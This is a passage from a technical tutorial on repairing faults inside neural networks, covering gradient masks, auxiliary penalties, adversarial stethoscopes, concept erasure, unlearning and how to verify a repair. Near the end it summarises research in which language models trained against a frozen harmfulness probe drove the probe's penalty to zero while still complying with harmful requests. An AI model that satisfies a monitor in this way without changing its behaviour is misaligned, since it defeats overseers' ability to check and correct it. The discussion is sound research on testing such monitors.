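x = m × act + (1 − m) × stop(act).

Here act is a layer's output and stop is the stop-gradient operator. The value of x always equals act, but gradients flow back only where the mask m is 1. The mask can differ between training examples, so an engineer can choose which examples train which part.

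Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraw them. They used the digits 0 to 4 to train only the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to train only the last 16, and added a penalty that kept the numbers small. A separate decoder that received only the last 16 numbers could redraw 5 to 9, but it drew nearly the same thing for every digit from 0 to 4.

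In the adder, a stop-gradient on u1 and u2 where they enter the carry unit confines the penalty to that unit.

### Supervising an intermediate value

The adder's penalty suits cases where a part computes the wrong value and the engineer can supply the right one for each training example. Joint training of concept bottleneck models uses the same form of penalty, and a penalty of this form on running sums repaired a transformer that multiplies numbers. If a value is spread over many units, the engineer can attach a probe to read it and backpropagate the probe's error into the network.

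A language model can receive this kind of supervision through questions. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes training a model on a stream of events, with questions inserted at chosen points about what has happened so far. The error in each answer is added to the usual loss for predicting the next token. This extra loss applies only to the answers, but its gradient also passes through the model's processing of the events and questions, so it can change how the model stores evidence and keeps it as more events arrive.

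An auxiliary penalty can prescribe too much. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares ways to train models that reason in internal activations instead of written steps. Rigid geometric constraints on those activations caused a severe loss of information. A decoder recovered the written steps from them with much higher error than with the best alternative. An engineer who knows what a value should mean, but not how the network should encode it, can use interchange intervention training, which prescribes only how swapping activations between inputs should change the output.

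### Penalising reliance on a forbidden input

Supplying correct values doesn't help when a part uses something it should ignore. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, designed a penalty for this fault. (Andolfi and Giunchiglia's paper on reasoning shortcuts has the same title.) Apart from a small standard penalty on large weights, their loss is

L = task loss + λ Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk )².

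Here x_nd is input d of example n, such as one pixel of a picture, and p_nk is the probability the network gives to class k. A_nd is 1 if the engineer forbids that input and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the log-probabilities would change if the input changed slightly, and the penalty shrinks it wherever A_nd is 1.

The best-known test in "Right for the Right Reasons" put a small grey square in a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. When training penalised the network for relying on the square, it scored 96% on the test, matching the same design on unaltered digits. In another test, with tiny coloured images, annotating 50 examples from a much larger training set was enough to switch the network from one rule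 to another, provided that every training batch included some of them.

*Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) applies the idea to text. Its penalty is the average squared attribution score of words that the classifier should not rely on. An attribution score estimates how much a word contributed to the prediction. A second penalty, which pulled together the internal representations of original and altered sentences, was unnecessary, since the classifier did best without it on the hardest transfers between subjects.

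If we know a network's structure, we can forbid a connection inside it. In the leaky adder, the output takes its last digit from the second decimal of c. A change of 0.01 in c changes that digit by 1, so the derivative is 100 and the penalty, which is the derivative squared, is 10,000. To reduce the penalty, training has to weaken the connection from c to the last digit, and the task loss then pushes the output to take the digit from the units path.

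Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested internal penalties of this kind on much larger networks. The simplest is

P = average of ( ∇s(z) · v )²,

where z is the list of activations at some layer, s is the score that later layers compute from z, and v is the direction in which z moves when the unwanted concept changes. Their first task was to tell landbirds from waterbirds. All 2,066 training pictures showed landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so nothing in the labels favoured the bird over the background. To find v, they placed 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaged the difference in activations. They scored each network on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it handled worst. Ordinary training scored 51.6%, and the penalties raised this to between 93% and 97.7%.

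Different versions of the penalty change different weights. The simple version penalizes the derivative of s. If s is a weighted sum of the activations, that derivative is just the weights, so the penalty changes what later layers read. Another version multiplies the derivative by the activation along v, and training can reduce this penalty by making earlier layers stop encoding the background. In Fel and colleagues' experiments, the multiplied version made the network's representations of the same class on land and water merge, while the simple version kept them apart. The simple version is therefore the better choice if other parts of the network still need the background information.

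### Neural stethoscopes

The remaining kind of penalty deals with leakage: it trains a part to hide information that the part should not carry. Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2018), in *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes*, treated this as one of three settings of the neural stethoscope, the side branch described in the first section. In every setting, the stethoscope trains to reduce its own prediction error, L_s. The main network trains on

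L = L_y + λ × L_s,

where L_y is the task loss. With λ at zero, the stethoscope is a probe and the main network ignores it. A positive λ changes the main network so that the stethoscope does better, which promotes the information. A negative λ rewards the main network for making the stethoscope fail, which suppresses it. This last setting is adversarial training, because the two networks pull in opposite directions.

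Fuchs and colleagues' main network judged from pictures whether towers of blocks would stand. A tower stands if, at every joint, the centre of mass of everything above the joint lies over the area of contact. Checking only whether each block's own centre of mass lies over the block below can give the wrong answer. This test fails a block that sticks out too far even when the blocks above hold it in place, and it can pass a tower that leans a little at every joint and falls.

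Fuchs and colleagues simulated 4,000 towers and rendered each from 16 angles. They made 1,000 towers for each combination of the true answer and the shortcut's answer. The two answers agree in "easy" towers and disagree in "hard" ones.

| Towers in the training data | Accuracy on easy towers | Accuracy on hard towers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 98% | 94% |
| Easy only | 97.5% | 66.5% |
| Hard only | 50.5% | 50.5% |

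The network trained on hard towers answered "unstable" for about two thirds of the towers in every category, so it had learned almost nothing.

Stethoscopes at successive layers predicted both local and true stability with increasing accuracy until late in the network, where accuracy on local stability fell while accuracy on true stability kept rising. Their predictions of the position of the joint where the tower gives way also improved steadily through the network. Fuchs and colleagues took this as a sign that the joint's position would help with the task and that local stability was a distraction.

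An auxiliary penalty can also promote useful features. "Scrutinizing and De-biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes" retrained a network that predicts whether block towers are stable, using hard towers and an added stethoscope, a small network that reads the main network's features. The stethoscope had to predict which joint would fail, and average accuracy on stability rose from 51% to 90%. The joint's position indicates where in the tower to look, which the label "unstable" does not.

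They then tested suppression by training the main network on easy towers while training a stethoscope to read local stability from it. With a negative λ, accuracy on hard towers rose from about 66% to 88%, and accuracy on easy towers stayed high. The stethoscope's training data included hard towers, though without the true answers. These extra pictures alone don't explain the gain, because using them with a positive λ made the network rely even more on the shortcut and do worse on hard towers.

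In the leaky adder, an adversarial branch would predict the units digit from c. The penalty should not push the branch's accuracy below 19%, which the carry alone allows, because going lower would penalize the carry unit for representing the carry. Fuchs and colleagues found a similar limit. When the penalty was strong enough to drive the stethoscope's accuracy below chance (50%), the network's answers again became more correlated with local stability, because the network had to extract that information to make the stethoscope's predictions wrong.

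### Choosing λ

The best λ in one project is a poor guide to the next, because penalties come in different units.

| Work | Penalty | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Squared derivatives for forbidden inputs | 1,000 in most tests |
| Fuchs and colleagues | Error in naming the failing joint | 0.5 to 16 |
| Fuchs and colleagues | Adversarial term for local stability | Useful up to a size of about 10 |
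| *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* | Squared attribution of flagged words | 0.1 |
| Fel and colleagues | Reliance on a direction for excessive agreement | Best values found between 0.1 and 1 |

The last row comes from language models with 7 to 32 billion weights, trained not to abandon an answer just because the user disputes it. The best λ stayed within the same order of magnitude at all sizes, so finding it on a small model may reduce the searching needed on a larger version.

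Choosing λ by accuracy on held-out data, the usual method, fails when that data contains the same shortcut as the training data, because the network that relies on the shortcut then scores best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty term is about as large as the task loss. In their tests, a λ off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger one overwhelmed the task loss and reduced the network to guessing. Choosing λ on a small held-out set without the shortcut is better still. Fel and colleagues had such a set for the birds, with every test bird shown on both backgrounds.

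Equal losses don't guarantee equal gradients. The adder's task loss can be large while its gradient at the carry unit is zero. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* divides each loss by its number of tokens so that long event streams don't outweigh short answers, and still concludes that λ depends on the model. Both gradients are worth measuring at the weights they share, since λ controls a trade-off only there. If a stop-gradient confines the adder's penalty to the carry unit, no other loss trains those weights, so λ affects only how fast they change. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) applies the same principle to probes on a text generator, where a stop-gradient between the main network and the probes removes the need to balance their losses.

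### Retraining one path or everything

Retraining the whole adder could introduce errors into answers that were correct. Suppose the tens path adds an adjustable constant to its total, and the output isn't rounded. The total is 1 too low on 24 of the 100 pairs, so a squared-error task loss would raise the constant towards 0.24, the average shortfall. At that value, answers that used to be exact would be 2.4 too high. Freezing the tens path until the carry is right prevents this.

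Fuchs and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits also support a narrow target. They gave a network hints about the right answer that were reliable in training but useless in the test. When the hints had their own encoder, and the adversarial stethoscope read only that encoder, the network learned to ignore even perfect hints and read the digits. When they drew the hints into the picture, so that hints and digits shared one encoding, the gains were smaller. A strong penalty then did harm, because the network could hide the hint by suppressing all information about the picture, including the digit.

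In larger networks, freezing the earlier layers also keeps the penalty's target fixed. When all the weights were trainable in Fel and colleagues' bird task, training moved the background information away from the penalised direction, so they had to recompute the direction, usually every 100 steps. In one comparison, recomputing it every 50 steps raised the worst-case accuracy from about 85% to 95%. However, freezing limits a path to the information the earlier layers supply. If those layers have lost information the path needs, the engineer has to retrain them as well.

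The same mechanism affects when to switch the penalty off. In Fel and colleagues' mathematical model, an unwanted concept grows back at a rate proportional to its correlation with the remaining task error. If the shortcut still predicts errors on the training data, the penalty should stay on until training ends. The adder's carry penalty can stop once c is correct on held-out pairs, because the task loss sends the carry path no gradient that could undo the repair. If other losses reach the repaired part, it makes sense to lower λ gradually and keep measuring the value.

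### How penalties fail

Researchers planted a single shortcut in most early experiments and penalized it directly. Work from 2025 and 2026 found worse results under less simple conditions.

A penalty can conflict with the task loss. If the task gradient at a shared weight is 0.2 and the penalty gradient is −0.4, then λ = 0.5 makes them cancel, and the weight stops moving although both losses could still fall. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) gives this kind of conflict as one reason penalties on explanations can leave a network in a bad local optimum. Lowering λ may help, as may a stop-gradient that keeps the penalty away from the shared weight. A persistent conflict may also mean that the expected value is wrong.

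A wrong target can make the fault worse, as promoting local stability did for the towers. The error can be subtle. On the bird task with frozen earlier layers, Fel and colleagues reached about 90% when v was the average difference between backgrounds, but only about 80% when v came from a probe trained to detect the background. The probe's direction separates the backgrounds well, but activations may move in a different direction when the background changes.

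Penalising a broad group of inputs because one of them might be a shortcut is also risky. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) analyses penalties on weight size when a real cause and a shortcut are correlated. Suppose the two are identical in the training data and their weights must add up to 1. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights is the same for every split between them, so all the weight may end up on the shortcut. A penalty on the squared weights is lowest when each gets 0.5, which weakens the real cause and leaves half the weight on the shortcut.

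A network can also satisfy a penalty without computing what the engineer intended. After suppressing local stability, Fuchs and colleagues froze the main network and kept training the stethoscope. The stethoscope's accuracy recovered to what it would have been without suppression. The main network therefore still held the information, and had kept that accuracy low only by constantly changing how it stored the information. Suppression did improve results on hard towers, but the stethoscope's low score was a poor measure of what the network had lost.

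Penalties on derivatives can also miss a network's reliance on an unwanted value. The adder's answer depends entirely on whether c is above 0.5, but its derivative with respect to c is zero on both sides of the threshold, so a derivative penalty would not detect the reliance. Swapping c between examples and comparing the answers before and after would reveal it. Fel and colleagues' best result at a middle layer, 93.8%, came from a penalty that swaps the unwanted value in this way.

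Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measured how far explanations and behaviour can diverge. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut, which was a coloured patch, a telltale background or a colour cast over the whole image. Penalties on derivatives outside the clothing raised the share of the explanation that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy with the shortcut scrambled rose by at most 1.6 points on average, even though they had chosen λ to maximise that accuracy.

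Differences between the tests may explain why this result is so far from the large gains on grey squares and bird backgrounds. Dembinsky and colleagues' averages include results for weak shortcuts, which left little to correct, whereas Fel and colleagues made the background a perfect guide to the label and reported results for the worst combination. Fel and colleagues' penalty also targeted an internal direction measured from matched pairs of pictures, while Dembinsky and colleagues' penalty targeted individual pixels. The comparison gives some support to penalising a known internal value, though nobody has yet run both methods on the same data.

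Finally, a part can learn the right value while later parts fail to use it. In the adder with two faults, the penalty can make c correct for all 100 pairs, but accuracy stays at 55% because the penalty's gradient never reaches the tens path. The engineer then has to train the tens path on the task loss. Repairing the carry first helps here too, because a weight that multiplies the carry gets no gradient when the carry is 0. Only 21 pairs can train that weight when the carry unit is broken, compared with 45 after it is repaired.

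### When another repair is better

New training data is often simpler than a penalty when the engineer can remove the shortcut from the examples. In Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments, training on pictures with everything but the clothing masked out raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, three times the best gain from the penalties. Masking worked well for patches and strongly misleading backgrounds, but less well for colour casts, because it leaves the colour on the clothing. New data also helps only if a gradient reaches the faulty part, so more sums would not repair the adder's carry unit, however well the engineer chose them.

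Changing the architecture can create that gradient. If the tens path added c itself instead of checking whether it exceeds 0.5, every small change in c would change the answer, and the task loss could train the carry unit. But a c of 0.9 would then add only 0.9 instead of a full carry, so the answer would be slightly off until training pushed c close to 1. When a part can bypass its intended inputs, removing the extra route may be more reliable than penalising its use. The restricted counting module in Subramanian and colleagues' networks is an example.

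If the engineer knows exactly which weight is wrong, no training is necessary. Replacing 12.5 with 9.5 in the carry unit's formula makes the unit hold 0.1 when the digits sum to 9 and 0.9 when they sum to 10, which repairs all 24 failures. In the other broken adder, whose tens path requires c to exceed 0.8, the right edit is to lower that threshold to 0.5. A carry penalty would also correct the answers by pushing c from 0.6 to above 0.8, but it would retrain the carry unit, which already works, to compensate for the faulty threshold.

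Such edits are much harder in a trained network, where a function rarely sits in a few identifiable weights. Cloud and colleagues prepared for an edit in advance by adding extra neurons to a small language model and using gradient masks to direct learning about forests and trees into them. They then deleted the neurons and briefly retrained the model on other stories. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this removed what the model had learned about forests and trees more effectively than leaving the labelled stories out of training. They suspect that attempts to delete an ability from a finished model often fail because all the weights involved are so hard to find.

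## Checking that the repair worked

After retraining, the engineer runs the adder on the 24 pairs of units digits it used to get wrong, and all 24 answers are right. This is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the retraining targeted those pairs. The engineer still has to find out whether the adder carries correctly on pairs it didn't train on, whether it still gets the other 76 pairs right, and whether c is the reason its answers are right.

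### Five tests in order

Suppose the engineer retrained on 18 of the 24 failing pairs and held back six: 4 + 6, 5 + 6, 5 + 7 and their reversals. The tests then go as follows.

1. Run the failures used in the retraining.
2. Run fresh failures of the same kind, here the six held-back pairs.
3. Run the inputs that used to work.
4. Read the repaired intermediate value on every input.
5. Repeat the intervention. Flipping c should change the answer by 10.

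The table shows five ways the retraining could turn out. Only the first is a correct repair.

| Result of retraining | 18 retrained pairs right | 6 held-back pairs right | 76 old successes still right | Correct c, of 100 | Answers that change when c flips, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c fires at sums of 10 or more | 18 | 6 | 76 | 100 | 100 |
| c memorises the retrained pairs | 18 | 0 | 76 | 94 | 100 |
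| c fires at sums of 9 or more | 18 | 6 | 66 | 90 | 100 |
| A backup unit covers for c | 18 | 6 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| The tens path works out its own carry | 18 | 6 | 76 | 100 | 0 |

Each bad repair passes every test before the one that exposes it. In the fourth row, the backup unit from the earlier example has learned to compensate for sums of 11 and 12 as well as 10, so every answer is right even though c is as wrong as before. In the last row, the penalty corrected c, but the tens path learned to compute the carry from the units digits, so nothing uses c any more.

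Skipping the second test is a common mistake in machine unlearning, which means training a model to forget particular facts. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examined methods that train against specific phrasings of those facts. When tested on paraphrases not used in training, 77–87% of the resulting models still retained the facts. Methods that edited the weights directly removed the facts across phrasings, but they also damaged knowledge the model was supposed to keep, which is the kind of harm the third test is meant to detect.

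### Fixed and broken answers

The repair that fires at sums of 9 or more fixes all 24 failures but breaks the ten pairs that sum to 9, so 24 + 35 now gives 69 instead of 59. Accuracy rises from 76% to 90%. A repair that fixed only 14 of the failures and broke nothing would also reach 90%, so the accuracy figure alone doesn't reveal that this repair introduced a new fault.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) named an input that goes from right to wrong after an update a negative flip, and measured the damage as

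negative flip rate = (inputs right before and wrong after) / (all inputs).

*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides this rate by the new model's error rate to get the share of the new model's errors that the update caused. For the adder that carries at 9, the share is 10% / 10%, or 100%, so every mistake it makes is new. For the incomplete repair, the share is zero.

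Researchers now apply the same measure to language models. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), some use it to track the damage caused by new versions and by training on human preferences. It also describes an earlier method that limits the rate to zero or a small constant during the update.

### An audit of tool-using language models

Counts of fixed and broken answers still leave out wrong answers that change into different wrong answers. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, recorded what each changed answer became in language models that can use tools such as a flight search. Such a model has to choose between calling a tool, asking for missing information, answering directly and declining. For each test item, Li and Li had the model score four prewritten replies, one per action, and took the highest-scoring reply as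 its choice.

They then looked for frequent confusions, such as calling a tool when the model should have declined. For each one, they trained a linear probe to detect when the confusion seems to be happening. If the probe fires, the model processes the input again with a fixed direction added to its activations at an earlier layer. Unlike retraining, this intervention leaves the weights unchanged, but the results can be tracked the same way.

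The table counts five possible outcomes of the repair for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, on the inputs where the detector fired. A wrong answer of the targeted kind can stay the same, become right, or change to a different wrong action. An answer that was already right can stay right or become wrong.

| Before | After | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Same wrong action | 47 |
| Wrong | Right action | 107 |
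| Wrong | Another wrong action | 46 |
| Right | Still right | 41 |
| Right | Broken | 52 |

The intervention corrected 107 wrong answers and broke 52 right ones, a net gain of 55. But those 52 were more than half of the right answers it touched, and 46 of the 153 wrong answers it changed went to another wrong action. The same change, from calling the flight search to asking the user for information, corrected the answer when the user hadn't named a departure city, replaced one wrong action with another when the model should have declined, and broke a right answer when the user had already given every detail.

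The damage rate depends on the denominator. The 52 broken answers are 19.7% of the 264 that the model originally got right, but 55.9% of the 93 that the detector fired on. The second figure better measures the intervention's effect when it acts. Retraining has no detector, but an engineer can use the number of inputs whose intermediate value changed as the denominator instead. The adder that carries at 9 breaks 13% of all the answers that were originally right, and all ten of those whose carry changed.

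The audit also needed controls, because a model that is often wrong may improve under almost any intervention. On Phi-3.5-mini, a random direction of the same size produced a net gain of 14, and so did the intended direction with its sign reversed. On Mistral-7B, the intended direction produced a net gain of 12, below the average of 29 for random directions. Retraining the adder with shuffled carry labels would be a comparable control.

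### Forty fixed and none broken, or 41 fixed and two broken

Li and Li used Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to compare their intervention with a simpler method that adds a fixed amount to the output scores without changing the activations.

| | Change to activations | Shift in output scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, all 548 test items | 40 | 41 |
| Broken, all 548 test items | 0 | 2 |
| Net gain | 40 | 39 |
| Targeted errors that became right | 38 | 37 |
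| Targeted errors that became another wrong action | 14 | 21 |

The table is poor evidence that either method is better, and Li and Li explicitly decline to conclude that the change to activations is cleaner. They had not planned this comparison in advance, and neither difference in the last two rows is statistically significant (p = 1.0 and p = 0.189). The order also changes between models. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the shift in scores corrected 44 of the targeted errors, against 37 for the change to activations, but it broke six right answers, against one. The table does show that similar totals can hide differences in what the answers changed to.

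For Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, the researchers fixed the direction, its strength and ten pass conditions before opening the test set. These included that the intervention had to beat 59 random directions, turn more than half of the errors it changed into the right action, and make at most 5% of right answers wrong. Both the measured value and the unfavourable end of its 95% confidence interval had to meet the limits on effects and damage.

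Only Qwen3-8B passed. On Qwen3-4B, 37 of the 64 wrong answers that changed became right (58%), but the interval ran from 46% to 70%. On Gemma-2-9B, 17 of 27 became right, and the interval again extended below 50%. Li and Li treat both results as insufficient evidence, not as proof that the interventions fail.

Even the pass leaves a gap. Qwen3-8B originally got 211 answers right, but the detector fired on only six of them. None broke, yet with six cases the true rate of breakage could be as high as 39%. If 5% of touched answers broke, the chance of seeing no break among n of them would be

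0.95ⁿ,

which first drops below 5% at n = 59. A single break raises the requirement to 93. None of the models met this standard, and the 5% condition that Qwen3-8B passed counted all 211 right answers, most of which the intervention never touched.

### Why the training probe can't certify the repair

The fourth test may need a probe. If the engineer used a probe in the penalty, the test needs a new one, because the information may only have moved to where the old probe can't detect it, as with Fuchs and colleagues' stethoscope.

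A repair can hide a leak without removing it. For 27 + 35, the leaky carry unit c holds 0.92 because its second decimal encodes the units digit. Suppose an adversarial branch predicts that digit from c rounded to two decimals. Training can satisfy the penalty by moving the digit to the fourth decimal, which makes c 0.9002. The branch's accuracy then falls to the 19% baseline, so the leak appears to be gone. But a new probe that reads four decimals recovers the digit every time, and a later layer could do the same.

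In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to tell positive from negative tweets while an adversarial branch tried to predict the author's race from the network's encoding. The race labels were estimated from the words and the author's location. Each label applied to half of the tweets, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Classifier predicting race from the encoding | Accuracy |
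|---|---|
| New classifier, no adversarial training | 64.5% |
| Adversarial branch during training | 49.0% |
| New classifier after adversarial training | 56.0% |
| New classifier, tweets not used in that training | 59.7% |

For the 56.0% result, the new classifier used the same architecture and data as the branch, so neither a bigger model nor extra examples explains the gap. Adversarial training had removed only some of the information. Using five branches lowered the new classifier's score to 54.8%, and with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that nobody should trust the branch's score without checking it against a separately trained classifier, preferably on unseen data.

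A year later, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, repeated the gender and age experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). New classifiers scored between 53% and 54% on held-out tweets from the original collection, but mostly fell to about chance on other collections. For gender, they scored 50.7% and 52.6% on two other sets of tweets. Much of the apparent leakage was therefore specific to the original collection. The paper didn't retest race, where the original evidence was strongest. A new probe can evidently overstate how much information remains, just as the training probe understates it, so the final check needs data from a new collection as well as a new probe.

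The check also needs more than one kind of probe. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that linear removal methods give guarantees only against linear probes, and Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, also found earlier methods vulnerable to nonlinear probes. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, used five probes on held-out data: a linear one, a set of decision trees and three small neural networks. Most well-known methods failed to remove demographic information, so the researchers chose one that worked. On a census dataset, it reduced the probes' score from 0.93 to 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing, but the network's score on its main task also fell, from 0.89 to 0.79. The demographic groups differed in the outcome the network had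 to predict, so the method had removed some useful information too.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested training language models with penalties based on probes for harmful content. With a frozen probe, the penalty reached zero while the models kept complying with harmful requests, and new probes still detected harmfulness. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, behaviour improved. A similar penalty for dishonesty raised one model's honesty score from 0.47 to as much as 0.75. After training, new linear probes could still detect both properties almost as well as before.

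That is evidence that training on a probe doesn't always ruin probes as a way to check a model. But not all of the better-behaved models were good. They explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish", and many other replies were disrupted text. In Li and Li's terms, many wrong answers had changed to other wrong answers, which a probe for harmfulness would not detect.

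### Seeds and later training

Training starts from random choices, so one successful run could be lucky. Li and Li ran their whole procedure on Phi-3.5-mini with five random seeds. The net gain stayed between 53 and 67, but the number of broken answers ranged from 16 to 52. The detector threshold and strength were also chosen separately for three of the runs, so the seeds alone may not explain the spread. The net gain alone would make the procedure look very stable. It is safer to report fixed and broken counts for every seed and to judge the repair by the worst run.

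Further training can also undo a repair, as the next section describes for the bird classifier. Work on unlearning suggests that this depends heavily on the kind of training. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a small model that no longer output a memorised secret produced it again after one to three training steps on the secret itself, but not after fifty steps on other material. The edit had only suppressed the secret, since a probe could read it from the edited model throughout.

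The speed at which a network recovers a forgotten ability is a useful measurement. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) showed image classifiers five examples of a class that they had supposedly forgotten. After two of the forgetting methods, the classifiers regained 90% accuracy on that class sooner than classifiers retrained without it, which suggests that some information about the class had survived.

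For the adder, the engineer can switch the penalty off, continue training on ordinary sums and watch c, which should stay the same unless the earlier layers that feed it change. A second run could include the data most likely to revive the fault, such as sums with the old wrong answers as labels. Any network would eventually learn those answers, so the fair comparison is with an adder that never had the fault.

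### A regression test for an intermediate value

Programmers who fix a bug usually add a regression test, an automatic check that fails if the bug returns. Most regression tests for neural networks check the network's outputs. When the network's internal structure is known, a test can check a value computed inside it.

| Check on the adder | Input | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| No false carry | The 10 pairs that sum to 9 | c is below 0.2 |
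| No missing carry | The 24 pairs that used to fail | c is above 0.8 |
| Removing the carry matters | 27 + 35 with c set to 0 | The answer is 52 |
| Adding a carry matters | 21 + 34 with c set to 1 | The answer is 65 |
| No leak | A new probe for the units digit, reading c | Accuracy is no better than 19% |

The limits on c are deliberately stricter than the 0.5 at which the tens path counts a carry. If later training lowers c from 0.9 to 0.55, every answer stays right, but the test fails and warns the engineer before a further drop causes errors.

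If the value is spread over many units, the engineer should save the labelled examples and the instructions for training the probe, and use them to train a new probe on the repaired network. Activations can shift when the network is trained, so the old probe may indicate a fault in a healthy network or miss a real one. The new probe needs the same controls as the original.

### Accepting or rejecting a repair

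The engineer should set the limits before looking at the results, as Li and Li did, because it is easy afterwards to find a reason why the failed test didn't matter. A reasonable standard for accepting a repair is that, on every seed:

- it fixes held-back failures about as reliably as the ones in the retraining data;
- it breaks no old successes if the engineer can test them all, and otherwise the upper confidence limit on breakage, among inputs whose intermediate value changed, is below an agreed ceiling;
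- the intermediate value is right on boundary cases, according to a direct reading or a new probe on new data;
- changing that value changes the answer as the design requires;
- the gain clearly exceeds that of a control such as shuffled labels;
- the result survives a period of further training without the penalty.

If the sample is too small to settle one of these, the repair is not yet confirmed and the engineer needs more test inputs. The engineer can usually tell from a clear failure what to do next. If the network fails on held-back pairs, it needs more varied training examples. If the broken pairs sum to 9, it needs examples just below the threshold. If the answers are right but c is wrong, the engineer should look for a backup path. If c is right but flipping it has no effect, the tens path is getting the carry from another source, and the engineer can repeat the repair with the tens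 path frozen.

An engineer may still use a rejected repair for a while. An adder that is right 90% of the time is better than one that is right 76% of the time, provided its users know that sums ending in 9 have become unreliable.

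## Two repairs in full: a multiplying transformer and a bird classifier

Ordinary training doesn't teach a small transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers, although the same transformer can learn to. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a model with two layers and four attention heads per layer on 80,800 problems and their answers. It got under 1% of new problems completely right, and a model with 12 layers and eight heads per layer did no better. Much larger models may do better, since Bai and colleagues cite one with 2 billion weights whose accuracy levelled off at 95%.

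The small model still got about 81% of individual digits right. If its errors had been independent and equally likely in each of an answer's eight digits, about 19% of the answers would have been fully correct. The errors were probably therefore concentrated in particular digits.

Bai and colleagues then trained the same small architecture on examples that initially included the steps of long multiplication between the question and the answer. After every pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the question and answer were left. This model got all 1,000 test problems right. The architecture could evidently do the task, so the fault lay in how ordinary training had set the weights.

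### The running sum

Long multiplication has an intermediate value that contains everything needed for the next digit. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them a0, a1, … and b0, b1, …. For column k of the answer,

s_k = sum of a_i × b_j over all pairs with i + j = k
running sum_k = s_k + carry_(k−1)
digit_k = last digit of running sum_k
carry_k = running sum_k divided by 10, rounded down

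The table works this out for 12 × 34.

| Column | Products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The digits, read from the bottom up, give 408.

With four-digit factors, the middle columns are much harder. The fourth digit from the right depends on ten products, four in its own column and six in the columns to its right, which affect it through carries. For 9999 × 9999, the running sum in that column is 350 and the carry is 35.

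### Comparing the failed model with the successful one

Bai and colleagues tested which input digits each model used by replacing one input digit at random and measuring how much the scores for each output digit changed. They used 1,000 problems for each pair of input and output positions. In correct multiplication, a digit can affect its own column and every column to its left, and the successful model showed this pattern. In the ordinary model, the middle digits of the answer didn't respond properly to the lower digits of the factors.

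They also trained linear probes to read the running sum just after the second layer's attention heads. The probes' errors for the third to seventh digits from the right were much smaller in the successful model. Both models received the same digits, and a linear probe can't easily multiply digits, so this difference is better evidence that the successful model computes the running sum than a high score on one model would be.

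The attention patterns suggested how the successful model multiplies. Each first-layer head attends to a pair of digits, one from each factor, and stores information about their product at the current position. Second-layer heads later retrieve the products needed. For the third digit from the right, for example, the model stores a1 × b1 at the position of b2, and a second-layer head retrieves it from there.

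During training, the ordinary model first learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, then the third from the right. The loss on the other four levelled off and stayed there. Unlike the adder's carry unit, these four digits did send gradients back through the network, and by then they were the only digits still doing so. But the gradients didn't lead to weights that combined all the necessary products. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a set of weights that small changes can't improve even though much better weights exist.

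### Supervising the running sum

An engineer who knows long multiplication can calculate the correct running sum for every training problem, but can't tell from the arithmetic which part of a transformer should hold it. Bai and colleagues found the location partly by studying the successful model, where the second layer gathers the products and the running sum can be read just after that layer's attention heads.

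They attached a linear readout to two of the second-layer heads in a new model and trained it with an auxiliary penalty:

z_h,k = w_h · (output of head h when the model predicts digit k)
penalty = average over both heads and all eight digits of (z_h,k − running sum_k)²

For 12 × 34, both readouts should produce 8, 10 and 4, followed by zeros for the unused columns. With this penalty added to the task loss, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without training on written-out intermediate steps. It again learned the outer digits first, but this time it also learned the middle ones, finishing with the sixth from the right.

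The penalty specified a value for the model to compute but not how to compute it. The repaired model's attention partly resembled the successful model's, with first-layer heads that each attended to a pair of digits. But one of its second-layer heads also attended to all the digits it needed at once.

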